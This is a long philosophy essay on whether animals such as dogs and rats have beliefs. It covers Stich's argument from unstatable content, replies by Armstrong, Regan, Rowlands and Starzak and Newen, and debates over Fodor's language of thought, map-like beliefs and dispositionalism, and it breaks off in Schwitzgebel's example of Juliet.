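In the 1990s, Dickinson and his colleagues tested whether a rat stops pressing a lever because it believes that pressing produces the pellets, or because the lever reminds it of the pellets and the thought of them makes it feel sick. They trained rats to push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. After the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. A reminder from the pole should have affected both directions equally, so the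 rats must have known which movement produced which food.

That is a good reason to say that rats have states that work like beliefs and desires in Stich's theory, at least where food is concerned. It doesn't show that these states are sentences or are conscious, and there may be no precise English description of what the rat believes about the pole.

The experiments also support Stich's prediction that science would correct the everyday theory. According to common sense, hunger makes an animal want food and eating takes the desire away. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously been given the pellets when they weren't hungry. Apparently rats work less for pellets when full only after learning that pellets are less enjoyable then. The second clause of the theory of Fido,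 that going without food causes him to desire a bone, would need a similar qualification if dogs are like rats.

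## Whether a state can be a belief if nobody can say what is believed

The rats that pushed a pole in different directions for different foods had states that worked much like beliefs, but it is hard to say in English exactly what they believed about the pole. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich starts his case against animal beliefs from this difficulty.

### What Fido knows about bones

Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, goes outside and paws at the spot. We would naturally say he believes a meaty bone is buried in the yard. Stich objected that this can't be quite right, because Fido doesn't have the concept of a bone. He has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would show no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He might happily chew a plastic bone coated in flavored soy protein, and nobody could explain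 to him why it isn't a real one.

Most people wouldn't recognize a middle-ear bone either, and a good enough fake would fool anyone, but we could explain their mistake to them. Stich therefore compared Fido with a human being who was just as ignorant about bones and could never learn more. We would hesitate to say such a person had beliefs about bones, so we should hesitate to say it of Fido. The same reasoning applies to meat, yards and burying, and to almost any other belief we might attribute to a dog. If we can't say what Fido believes, it seems absurd to explain his digging by his beliefs.

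This argument requires only that *we* have a sentence for what Fido believes. Frey's argument requires Fido to hold a sentence true, and Davidson's requires him to understand that beliefs can be false.

### Armstrong's proposal

David Armstrong had noticed the same difficulty in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). His solution relies on two ways of reporting a belief. We can give an *opaque* report, in Ralph's own terms, by saying that he believes the man in the brown hat is a spy. Or we can give a *transparent* report by saying that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, although Ralph doesn't think of the man in the brown hat as Ortcutt. Any other name or description of the same man could replace "Ortcutt" in this second report, and it would still be true.

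Armstrong thought that our reports of animals' beliefs are transparent. Suppose we say that a dog believes his master is at the door. On Armstrong's account, the dog has a concept that picks out the same man as our words "his master", another that picks out the same object as "the door", and another that applies to much the same pairs of things as "at". We don't know what these concepts are. Armstrong thought animal psychologists could in principle find out, though it might take generations of work.

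Stich replied that no English construction works the way Armstrong needs. Transparent reports let us swap a name for another name for the same thing, but not a predicate for another predicate true of the same things. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class, and that by coincidence the people who are going to audit it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born. Armstrong needs to swap predicates too, because the dog's concept of being at something may differ from ours.

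Stich thought this objection superficial, since Armstrong could simply invent a verb that allows such swaps. Stich called it "believes*". In a simplified form, the definition is:

Fido believes* that *a* is F if and only if some opaque report that is true of Fido uses a term that refers to the same thing as *a* and a predicate that applies to the same things as F (or nearly so).

This definition assumes that some opaque report of Fido's belief is true, even if nobody knows which. Stich's deeper objection was that no amount of research would find a true report. Suppose psychologists discover that Fido treats something as a bone if and only if it has a long list of properties, including a certain range of shapes and certain organic molecules on its surface. An object with all these properties is lying in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. We still can't say he believes that there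 is a bone in front of him, for the reasons already given. It would be even worse to say he believes that an object with those shapes and molecules is there, since Fido knows no geometry or chemistry.

The example does show that knowing which things Fido treats as bones wouldn't give us an English sentence for how he thinks of them. But Armstrong described his proposal in terms of canine concepts, and it doesn't require every canine concept to have an English translation. He would have to give up his hope that psychologists will one day state exactly what the dog believes. He could still say which man and which door the belief is about, and that may be all we need to explain why the dog runs to the door.

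### Holism about content

Stich traced the difficulty to how people decide what someone believes. He thought we are comfortable saying what a person believes about something only if we can assume that she has many related beliefs much like our own. The underlying idea is *holism about content*, the view that what a belief is about depends on many other beliefs the person holds.

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson asked whether some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. The earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a very large, hot star, and he asked whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth. For Davidson, a belief needs a background of *true* beliefs. Stich thought it needs a background of beliefs that we *share*, since a creature with very few beliefs would be hard to describe even if all of them were true.

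*A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich's 1983 chapter, describes Mrs. T, an old woman who is gradually losing her memory. She once believed that President McKinley was assassinated. She can still say so after she has forgotten nearly everything connected with it, but by then it no longer seems right to say that she believes it. Her belief became less and less like the one other people express with those words, and there was no particular day on which she stopped holding it.

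This is convincing about McKinley, whom Mrs. T knows only from what she has learned about him, but less so about the ancients. They walked on the earth and grew their food in it, so most of us would say that their false beliefs were still about the earth. Fido likewise knows bones by smelling, carrying and chewing them, so his belief may be about a bone even if he has very few general beliefs about bones.

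### What follows from each answer

Stich concluded that we expect a belief to interact with perception, desires and other beliefs in the usual ways, and that we also expect to be able to say what it is a belief *that*. The beliefs of the people around us meet both expectations. But there could be organisms or automata whose states interact as our beliefs do but are, as a whole, so different from ours that we can't say what any of them is about. Should we call such states beliefs?

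Stich thought that if we say Fido has beliefs even though nobody can say what he believes, we lose our usual account of when a belief is true. Jones's belief that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. If no sentence can follow "Fido believes that", we can't say in the same way when Fido's belief is true. It also becomes unclear what it would mean for Fido to be rational, because rationality is largely a matter of reasoning in ways that usually lead from truths to other truths.

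This conclusion doesn't follow, because a belief may be true or false even if we can't state what would make it true. Stich's far-future scientist is presumably right or wrong about her theory, although we couldn't understand it. It is often obvious when a dog is wrong. If a fox dug up Fido's bone during the night, Fido is mistaken about something when he paws at the spot the next morning.

*The Beliefs of Mute Animals* (Gozzano 2007) distinguishes an animal's mistakes from malfunctions. A gauge can show water in an empty tank only if something is broken, and we correct the error by repairing it. The philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a cat toward an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Nothing is wrong with the dog's eyes or brain, and to correct its mistake we would have to give it information.

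Gozzano concludes that the dog's state has content, though less finely divided than the content of human beliefs. A dog can't have two beliefs that differ only in a name, as people can about Hesperus and Phosphorus, but it may growl at its master when he wears a mask and greet him once he takes it off. According to Gozzano, such differences in behavior show that how a thing appears matters for the animal but not for the gauge.

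If we instead count a state as a belief only when we can say what its content is, then animals have no beliefs. But we would also have to deny that the future scientist believes what she is telling her students, and that people in the distant past had beliefs if their picture of the world was too strange for us to describe.

Stich thought this answer would also make the notion of belief useless to science. The difference between beliefs and other states that work the same way would depend on how much the subject resembles us, which explains nothing about the subject's behavior. It would even vary with who was asking, so the scientist would have beliefs by her students' standard and none by ours, although nothing about her had changed. I think this is the best argument in Stich's paper, and it counts heavily against requiring a belief to have content that we can state.

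### "A little bit they do"

Stich nevertheless didn't conclude that Fido has beliefs, because he thought there was "no answer" to whether a state that works like a belief but has no content we can specify is a peculiar belief or no belief at all. Our everyday concept of belief doesn't divide the features of beliefs into necessary and optional ones. Having content that we can state is one of the more central features, so beliefs without it seem very odd. Stich expected that if scientists revised the concept to suit their purposes, content would be one of the first things they dropped, but he called the question "moot" for the concept as it is.

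Stich thought that someone could know everything about how a dog's mind works and still be unable to say whether the dog has beliefs, because it is unsettled how to apply the word "belief".

A concept can be indefinite in this way. But Stich's argument that the concept of belief is indefinite *about Fido* also depends on the claim that we can't say what Fido believes. If a rough statement of what he believes is good enough, Fido has both features we expect of a believer.

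### Regan on sharing part of a concept

Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* that a dog can share part of our concept of a bone. As Rowlands explains in *Animal Rights* (2009), Regan began by rejecting the "all-or-nothing" view of concepts, on which every belief a person has about trees helps to determine her concept of a tree. Almost any two people differ in some of their beliefs about trees, so on this view they would have different concepts of a tree and would be talking about different things whenever they talked about trees.

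Regan preferred a "more-or-less" view, on which people share a concept to the extent that they share beliefs. A child who knows that trees grow and need water, but has never heard of photosynthesis, has much of our concept of a tree. Regan then credited the dog with a *preference-belief* that bones satisfy a certain desire, such as a desire for a particular flavor, and are to be chosen to satisfy it. We believe this about bones and dogs too, and Regan held that such beliefs partly define our concept of a bone, so on his view the dog more or less has that concept.

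Rowlands thinks this reply fails, for three reasons. He argues that people with very different information about trees would still have trouble communicating, even if we say that they share the concept to some degree. He also suspects Regan of confusing degrees of confidence with degrees in what is believed. Someone can be more or less confident that there is a bone in the yard, but Rowlands sees little sense in saying that what she believes is *almost* that there is a bone in the yard. His main objection is that one belief is too few for a concept. Davidson and Stich require anyone with the concept of a tree to have many beliefs, though not the same list for everyone. Regan overlooked this possibility when he offered a choice between all of our beliefs and some of them.

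The objection about communication seems weak. A doctor and her patient can talk about his liver, although he has only a vague idea of what it does. It is also not so strange to say that two beliefs are nearly the same. Gozzano says that his own concept of an atom differs greatly from a physicist's, and that his four-year-old son might think of an atom only as a part that something is made of. If the boy thinks that everything is made of tiny parts, he believes something close to what the physicist believes.

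Rowlands is right that one belief is too few, but Fido surely has more than one. He expects a bone to be hard, to smell a certain way, to stay where he buried it, and to disappear if he leaves it near another dog. Regan could use all of these beliefs. They don't amount to knowing what a bone is, but they include most of what matters to a dog that wants to chew one.

Regan's own example has another problem, because the belief that bones satisfy a desire is partly about desires, and a dog may want things without thinking about wanting. It would be safer to say only that Fido expects the bone to taste good. Even then, we have used the word "bone" to report the belief that is supposed to show that he has part of the concept. Stich would ask what entitles us to use that word. If we answer that bones are what Fido looks for, picks up and chews, we are already identifying his belief by the things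 it is about.

### Reporting a belief by what it is about

Rowlands proposes to do that. He uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a distant planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Herbert lives on Earth and has a double on that planet. Each of them says "Water is wet", and by hypothesis the same things are going on in their heads. But Herbert's belief is about water and his double's is about the other liquid. Rowlands infers that the content of a belief has two parts, the thing it is about and the way the believer represents that thing. We can report a belief by mentioning either part.

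Suppose an explorer meets people who have never seen a camera and are terrified of his. They have hardly any of our beliefs about cameras, but the explorer can still find out that they fear the camera and not, say, the hat he always wears when he takes pictures. He can then say that they have some alarming belief about the camera, and go on to find out what that belief is. Perhaps they think the camera will take their souls. Rowlands says it would be absurd to insist that they can have no beliefs about the camera because they don't know what cameras are.

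Rowlands treats Malcolm's dog the same way, as believing, of that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson had already objected to this suggestion, on the grounds that such a report implies that the dog has some way of picking out the tree. Rowlands agrees that the dog must have one, but denies that we must know what it is. He gives the example of a dog scratching at the front door while its owner looks for her key. We need only know that the dog has detected *her*, which we can tell if it barks differently when other people come to the door.

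This is a good answer to Davidson, and it improves on Armstrong's because it doesn't imply that anyone will eventually find the exact words. But Rowlands doesn't say enough about Stich's panda objection. Calling the report transparent helps with "that tree" and "the cat", but not with "went up". If we say that Fido believes, of the bone, that it is buried there, Stich can still ask whether Fido has the concept of burying. We can often attribute less. "Fido believes, of that bone and that spot, that the one is in the other" attributes only a spatial relation, and the dog's digging is good evidence that he represents one like it. But we still have to choose one of our own words for part of what he thinks.

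Rowlands hopes that research could also tell us something about the dog's own way of thinking. A dog that treats squirrels, rabbits and rats alike may think of each as a "chaseable thing". If it has learned that some escape up trees and others down holes, and hunts them differently, it may think of a squirrel as a chaseable thing that can go up trees. These descriptions fit what a dog might care about much better than "squirrel" does. A strict follower of Stich would reply that "chaseable" is also an English word, connected to many of our other beliefs. So even Rowlands's best candidates are approximations, but that matters only if a belief report has to be exact.

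### Stich's later view

By 1983 Stich had given up the idea that two people either have the same belief or don't. *A Content Theory of Belief* argues that when we report someone's belief, we are saying that her state is *similar* to the one we would normally express with the same sentence. It distinguishes three kinds of similarity:

- **Causal-pattern similarity.** The two states interact in similar ways with perception, with other mental states and with behavior.
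- **Ideological similarity.** The two states belong to similar networks of beliefs.
- **Reference similarity.** The words that the two people would use to express their beliefs refer to the same things.

Which of these matters most depends on why we are asking. The Soviet Union was more like Canada if we are discussing climate, and more like Cuba if we are discussing politics. Reports of belief vary in the same way. Suppose the producers of a quiz show want to keep little Alice from winning the top prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation, and another objects that she knows it is mc². This is a fine thing to say, although Alice knows almost no physics. But if the question were whether she could use the equation to solve a problem, we would say that she doesn't really believe it.

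Even Mrs. T can seem to believe that McKinley was assassinated. In one imagined case, her husband appears to be getting painful electric shocks. She is told that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and that a green button will stop them if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Her choice is very hard to explain without saying that she believes McKinley was assassinated, because here we are interested in what her state makes her do rather than how much she remembers.

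The same applies to Fido when he chases a squirrel down an alley, loses sight of it, and barks at the foot of an oak. We would naturally say he believes that the squirrel is in the tree. But this sounds wrong once a skeptic points out that Fido couldn't tell a squirrel from a machine that looked and smelled like one, and that he doesn't know squirrels are animals. Stich concluded that his earlier verdict had been mistaken. He wrote that "the answer is clearly yes" if the question is whether an ordinary English sentence saying that an animal believes something is ever true. But the same sentence, about the same animal at the same moment, would be false in another conversation.

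On this view, whether Fido counts as having a belief can depend on what we are talking about, even though his state stays the same. What we are talking about changes how closely his state has to match ours for a given sentence to describe it. In the same way, a field can count as flat when we are looking for somewhere to camp but not when we want to play croquet.

Rowlands complains that Stich had no good reason to define reference similarity in terms of words, a definition that excludes creatures without words. The definition seems backward if a dog can have a belief about a particular cat. But the complaint matters less than Rowlands suggests, because Stich allowed that a dog's concept may have a causal history linking it to a particular object, and that such links sometimes affect how we describe what the dog believes.

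### Minimal belief

Starzak and Newen restate the argument against animal beliefs as two premises and reject both. The first is that we are entitled to say that an animal has beliefs only if we are entitled to say which beliefs it has. The second is that we are never entitled to say which beliefs an animal has.

One objection to the premise that we must know which beliefs an animal has is that the evidence for its having beliefs at all comes from a pattern of behavior over time. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers the same response every time, even though the behavior looks purposeful. When a predator approaches a piping plover's nest on foot, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. Plovers are more flexible than these ants because they can learn that a particular person is harmless, but their information about predators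 is still tied to one response. Once a plover takes something for a predator near its nest, it pretends to be injured again.

Sydney's belief that there is beer in the refrigerator isn't tied to one response in this way, because what she does also depends on what she wants. Starzak and Newen call such a state *decoupled*. They hold that an animal's states are more belief-like the wider the range of actions they can guide and the more freely they combine with other information and desires. Vervet monkeys seem to have both kinds of state. Their knowledge of eagles, leopards and snakes is closely tied to a different escape response for each predator, but they use their knowledge of social relations for many purposes.

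To have a *minimal belief*, on this account, a creature must have informational states that are sufficiently decoupled from its motives and can combine with other states. These states must have enough structure for the creature to represent one object as having different properties and different objects as having the same property. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex, for example, could represent an object as red, as round and as wooden. The creature must also be able to take in new information, sort it and revise its states accordingly. It can meet these conditions even if we don't know the exact content of its beliefs.

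Stich could have accepted most of this in 1979, since he already granted that animals have states that work like beliefs. He doubted whether we should call them beliefs when we can't say what they are about. Starzak and Newen therefore also need to answer the other premise, and they reply that we accept inexact reports of human beliefs all the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks that Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know his teacher's name, but the report still explains why he is crying.

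We also interpret a belief report according to who the believer is. A three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow probably can't say what an uncle is. But her belief explains why she is painting a picture for him, and we don't expect her to have the rest of an adult's beliefs about uncles. Starzak and Newen think we should understand reports of animals' beliefs in the same way, relative to what members of that species can generally do.

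Starzak and Newen's own reports of what an animal believes are sometimes more exact than the evidence supports. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning, they will find chocolate in a different arm at midday. Starzak and Newen report this as a belief that begins "given the evidence of finding normal food" and then refers to what "I" will find. Nothing in the experiment suggests that rats think about evidence or about themselves. We can instead say that the rat expects chocolate in that arm later in the day, which explains where it goes and claims much less.

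This seems to me the right way to answer Stich's argument. The report that Fido believes there is a bone buried in the yard is inaccurate in the ways Stich described, but we can use it to predict where Fido will dig, what he will do if he finds the bone, and that he will be disappointed if a fox got there first. It would mislead us only if we also expected him to know about skeletons. We can correct it where it matters by saying that he would be just as happy with a good imitation. Regan was right that concepts can be shared in part, and Rowlands was right that we can often identify what a belief is about without knowing how the believer thinks of it. Both points help explain why an inexact report can be good enough.

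Rough reports are possible because dogs have a good deal in common with people, who also eat, look for things and lose them. If a creature's perceptions and aims were completely unlike ours, we might establish that its states were decoupled, combined freely and changed with the evidence, and still have no idea what any of them was about. Stich's indecision is most reasonable in that case. But if belief is a functional state, such a creature has beliefs even though we cannot translate them.

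## Sentences in the brain without a spoken language

Fodor's theory of belief is both functional and sentence-based. He thought that a sentence in an inner code, the language of thought, plays the causal role of a belief. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that the best psychological theories of the day already assumed such a code, which philosophers often call *Mentalese*. The meaning of a Mentalese sentence depends on its words and their arrangement.

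### One sentence in two roles

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains it, Fodor's account comes to roughly this:

A creature believes that *p* if and only if it has an inner sentence that means that *p* and plays the causal role of a belief.

To define desiring that *p*, we replace "belief" with "desire" in the definition of believing that *p*. Philosophers often call the roles of belief and desire the "belief box" and the "desire box", but the boxes aren't places in the brain. A sentence is in Sydney's belief box if it affects her reasoning and actions in the way beliefs do.

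Suppose Sydney has an inner sentence meaning that there is beer in the refrigerator. If it is in her belief box and she wants a beer, she goes to the refrigerator. If the same sentence is in her desire box and she believes the refrigerator is empty, she goes to the shop. The sentence gives both states their content, and its role, which the box stands for, makes one a belief and the other a desire.

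The structure of inner sentences is supposed to explain how beliefs and desires work together. Suppose Fido wants his master to open the door, and believes that his master will open it if he scratches. On Fodor's theory, Fido's desire box contains a sentence meaning "my master opens the door", and his belief box contains one meaning "if I scratch, my master opens the door". A simple mechanism could detect that the desired sentence is also the second half of the "if" sentence, and put the first half, "I scratch", into his desire box. The mechanism would need no information about doors, so it would work equally well for other desires. Louise Antony, in a commentary on *The best game in town* (2023) by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, argues that this is how a belief and a desire can both cause an action and make it reasonable.

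A sentence-like code in the brain does not require speech. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, notes that a chimpanzee could have such a code. Fodor could therefore agree with Frey that believing involves a sentence, but deny that the sentence must belong to a public language. On this view, Fido can believe that the door is locked, and want it open, without knowing any English.

Fido also doesn't have to understand his inner sentences the way Zoltan had to understand "Snow is white". A computer can run its machine code without understanding it, because the code's physical form determines what the machine does next. This stops the regress about understanding that threatened Frey's account. Antony concedes that nobody has explained what makes Fido's inner sentence mean that the door is locked. But any other representation in Fido's brain, such as a map, would raise the same problem.

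### Productivity and systematicity

On a functional definition like Lewis's, Fido's belief could be a state with no parts, like a closed switch. Fodor had two main arguments that beliefs are built from parts. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, trace both to Noam Chomsky's work on language.

The argument from *productivity* starts with the idea that people have a limited stock of concepts but seem able to think endlessly many new thoughts. Porot and Mandelbaum ask how many kilograms of fresh citrus go to Antarctic research stations in a year. Hardly anyone has wondered about this before, but everyone can do so immediately. If thoughts had no parts, the brain would need a separate state ready for each one. A small stock of parts is enough if thoughts can reuse them. Ten names and five relations, such as "called" and "pushed", yield 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 thoughts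 about one person doing something to another, and putting thoughts inside other thoughts yields more.

Critics object that nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts. Fodor's defenders reply that people run out of time and memory, but the rules for building thoughts could still be applied. The evidence for such rules comes mostly from human speech. Some researchers have looked for it in baboons, which keep track of who outranks whom and can always add another member to the hierarchy. But diagrams can also be extended without limit, as when a rung is added to a drawing of a ladder, so this ability is weak evidence for sentence-like representations.

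The argument from *systematicity* starts from the fact that anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. It doesn't assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts. If each thought were a separate switch, this pairing of abilities would be a coincidence, since a brain could have one switch and lack the other. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, a brain that can form one already has what it needs to form the other. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn extended the argument to animals. On their view, an animal that can learn to pick out a square above a circle should also be able to learn to pick out a circle above a square.

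The way thoughts recombine is a good argument against states without parts, but it doesn't favor sentences over maps. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has pointed out that the parts of maps recombine too. Anyone who can draw a map with the well north of the barn can also draw one with the barn north of the well.

### Six properties of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore look for more specific signs of a language of thought. They list six:

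1. *Discrete constituents.* We can delete "square" from "pink square" and leave "pink" untouched. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch of paint shows both the color and the shape.
2. *Role-filler independence.* "Louise" is the same word whether Louise calls or receives the call, and the role of caller is the same whoever fills it.
3. *Predicate–argument structure.* Applying a predicate to a subject, as in "Louise is tall", produces something true or false.
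4. *Logical operators.* The system has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
5. *Inferential promiscuity.* The representations are available for inference automatically, without the help of a spoken language.
6. *Abstract content.* A symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or color.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six properties tend to occur together, so that finding one makes the others more likely. They don't claim that every language of thought has all six, and they think there may be many languages of thought, in different species or even within one brain. To avoid merely rediscovering the structure of English, they concentrate on areas that seem to have little to do with language, including vision, animal reasoning and people's automatic reactions.

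### Reasoning about hidden treats

In a simple test of reasoning without words, an experimenter uses a screen to hide which of two cups, A or B, gets a treat, then shows that A is empty. Many animals and two-year-old children choose B. They may have reasoned that the treat is in A or B, that it is not in A, and that it must therefore be in B. But in 2016 the psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that a subject could succeed without the concepts "or" and "not". It might think only that there may be a treat in A and that there may be one in B, then drop the first thought on seeing that A is empty.

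Mody and Carey therefore used two pairs of cups and hid one treat in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must contain a treat, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. How often subjects pick the certain cup depends on how they decide:

| How the subject decides | How often it picks the certain cup |
|---|---|
| Avoids the empty cup and guesses among the other three | a third of the time |
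| Imagines one definite place for each treat and picks between the two | half the time |
| Works out which cup must contain a treat | always |

Irene Pepperberg, Carey and others gave Griffin, a grey parrot, a version of this test with cashews as treats. Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-old children. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that at least some animals probably have inner symbols for "not" and "or".

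Carey's commentary on their article rejects this conclusion. In later studies, children aged two and a half picked the certain cup half the time, as did about 80 percent of three-year-olds. Chimpanzees did the same. We would expect this if they imagined one place for each treat and forgot that one of these places was a guess. Carey adds that fifteen-month-olds fail even the two-cup test, choosing the empty cup half the time, while seventeen-month-olds pass. By about that age, children also understand the words "no" and "not".

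Carey's explanation fits the children and the chimpanzees well, but not Griffin, who would have chosen the certain cup only half the time if it were right. But Griffin is a single bird, and Pepperberg had taught him English words, so he is not an ideal example of a mind without language. Even if speechless creatures have no logical operators, they may still have inner sentences. Porot and Mandelbaum point out that a creature might be able to think that it is cold, and to think that there are rabbits in the park, without being able to join the two thoughts with "and".

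### Learning about Ibbonif

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also discuss experiments on *implicit attitudes*, the quick evaluations people make without deliberating. Many psychologists have taken these to be mere associations, so that seeing a man's name next to unpleasant words would be enough to make people dislike him. In 2021 Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham told participants that a green circle would mean that a man called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and a purple pentagon that he was malicious. The participants then saw one of the shapes and took an implicit association test, which measures attitudes by how quickly people sort names and words into categories.

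All the participants had read one good word and one bad word about Ibbonif, so mere associations should have canceled out. Instead, their attitudes depended on the shape they were given. When Kurdi and Dunham gave people an "if" sentence and no shape, those people formed no attitude.

The most telling result came from participants who read that a green circle would mean that Ibbonif was malicious, and then saw an orange square, which implies nothing about Ibbonif. Those who had accepted a fallacious argument on a separate question formed a negative attitude anyway, while those who had rejected it formed none. So even the errors in people's quick evaluations matched the errors in their reasoning, which is hard to explain by association. But the participants were adults reading English, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about how dogs think.

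### Objections to the evidence

In another commentary, Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery object that a brain that doesn't use inner sentences might also have the six properties. Suppose a language of thought and some rival format are equally likely, and a brain has a 90 percent chance of having a given property if it uses a language of thought and a 60 percent chance if it uses the rival format. Finding the property raises the probability of a language of thought from 50 percent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Four such properties would raise it to about 84 percent, but only if they were independent of one another on both hypotheses. If a rival format that has one of them usually has the others, the other three add little.

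Attah and Machery think some rivals are like this, including certain artificial neural networks. They also note that no area of psychology in the article showed more than four of the six properties. The area that showed four was the study of *object files*, the mental records people use to keep track of the things they see. People who look at several objects sometimes remember the color of one as the color of another, which suggests that the brain stores the color separately from the object. Ned Block replies that such errors reveal the format of working memory, and that perception is more like a picture. He may be right, but his point matters more for theories of perception than for theories of belief, since remembering what color something was is much like believing it was that color.

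Other critics doubt that people think as the hypothesis implies. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators fit human thinking poorly. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), a commentary whose subtitle calls the hypothesis "Wrong, but sometimes useful?", suggests that it may be a convenient simplification of processes that don't fully have these properties. This seems to me the most serious objection. We can predict where water will run by supposing that it looks for the easiest way down, even though water doesn't compare routes. Likewise, reasoning that looks logical might come from a process that only approximates logic.

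### Evidence about brains

If the hypothesis is more than a convenient simplification, brains must be able to process inner sentences. Chalmers, in his commentary, accepts that thoughts have parts that combine as words do, but rejects the stronger claim that thinking consists of computations on those parts. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, draws a similar distinction and divides the stronger claim into two kinds. In the *classical* version, which was Fodor's, inner sentences are digital, like the strings of symbols in an ordinary computer, while in *nonclassical* versions they are not.

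A digital computer processes a string based only on which symbols it contains and their order. But neurons send trains of electrical pulses whose rate and timing vary by degrees. Piccinini argues that we know enough about how nervous systems work to rule out the classical version. He thinks the evidence supports a more modest view, that some representations in human brains have part of the structure of natural language, but the brain processes them in ways that depend on much more than that structure.

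Graded signals alone don't settle whether the brain processes digital sentences. The voltages in a computer also vary by degrees, and engineers design circuits that treat one range as 0 and another as 1. Fodor's defenders can say that neurons may do something similar, and that neuroscience explains only how the brain carries out the computations that psychologists discover. Piccinini answers that a brain can't process digital sentences without suitable components, so neuroscience bears directly on whether it does. This seems right, and anyone who thinks the brain has such components should be able to say what they are.

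Piccinini's own version gives little support to the view that dogs have inner sentences, because it concerns human abilities that support natural language and draw on it. If he is right, Fido may have no inner sentences. But Frey would still have to show that Fido needs them to believe anything, since a map might be enough.

### Beliefs as maps

Ramsey compared a belief to a map by which we steer. Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, developed the idea that a believer has an internal map. Research on animals provides independent evidence for such maps. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate by "cognitive maps", and many scientists came to agree as behavioral and neural evidence accumulated.

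Suppose Fido has an inner map of the yard that marks his own position and that of the bone beside the fence. If he wants the bone, he can use the map to reach it, or to find another way if someone has shut the gate. If he wants to avoid a larger dog that is chewing the bone, he can use the map to stay away. The map changes with what he perceives and guides different actions depending on what he wants, so it plays the role of a belief. A second map, of how he wants things to be, could play the role of a desire.

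Logic is hard to represent with maps, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the negation of a map is not a map. If Fido learns that there is no bone beside the fence, he can remove the mark, but a blank space might also mean that he doesn't know what is there. "Or" is even harder to represent. If the bone is either beside the fence or under the tree, marking both places would represent two bones. Fido could keep two maps, but then something would have to represent them as alternatives, which is what "or" does. Porot and Mandelbaum allow for mixed systems of this kind, in which logical operators join whole maps.

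A person can believe that a concert is off unless Plácido Domingo sings or Gustavo Dudamel conducts, and it is hard to see how a map alone could represent that. So human beliefs are probably not all maps. But we don't know that dogs have beliefs with this logical structure, and a map may be enough for most of what a dog does. Many cognitive scientists accept that brains use several formats, and Fodor himself thought that mental images could exist alongside inner sentences. If a map can play the role of a belief, then having beliefs doesn't require inner sentences.

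### The chess program and its queen

Dennett doubted that a belief requires an inner representation of its content in any format. In a review of Fodor's book, he recalled that the designer of a chess program had said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". We could also say that it wanted to. This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no statement that it should bring out its queen. Such a tendency could arise if a program scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces attack. It would often bring out the queen, because the queen can attack more squares than any other piece.

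Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules for using them. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces, but it doesn't look up a rule about its queen, so no such rule has to be stored in it. People likewise draw conclusions from "if" sentences without consulting a rule of logic. Fodor required an explicit representation only when a belief or desire is a step in someone's thinking. This also helped him explain beliefs that people hold without having thought about them. You presumably believed that there were no elephants on Jupiter before you read this sentence, though no sentence in your brain represented it.

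The reply is convincing about the queen. If the program chooses moves by their scores, it will leave its queen on its starting square whenever another move scores higher, so bringing out the queen is a side effect of pursuing high scores. But the elephant example shows that Fodor's theory covers only some of what we ordinarily call belief. He accepted this because he wanted to identify states that play much the same role as ordinary beliefs and could figure in a scientific theory. Someone who wants a theory of ordinary belief may prefer one that covers the elephant example without making an exception for it.

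### Saying one thing and doing another

Eric Schwitzgebel defends *dispositionalism*, the view that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. For example, you would say no if someone asked whether elephants live on Jupiter, and you would be astonished if a space probe photographed one there. Having enough dispositions like these is all it takes to believe that no elephants live on Jupiter. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend representationalism, the view that the belief is a stored representation that produces such dispositions.

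The two views differ on a case of Schwitzgebel's about Juliet, a white philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of class her black students never look bright to her, and when one of them says something clever, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had said it.

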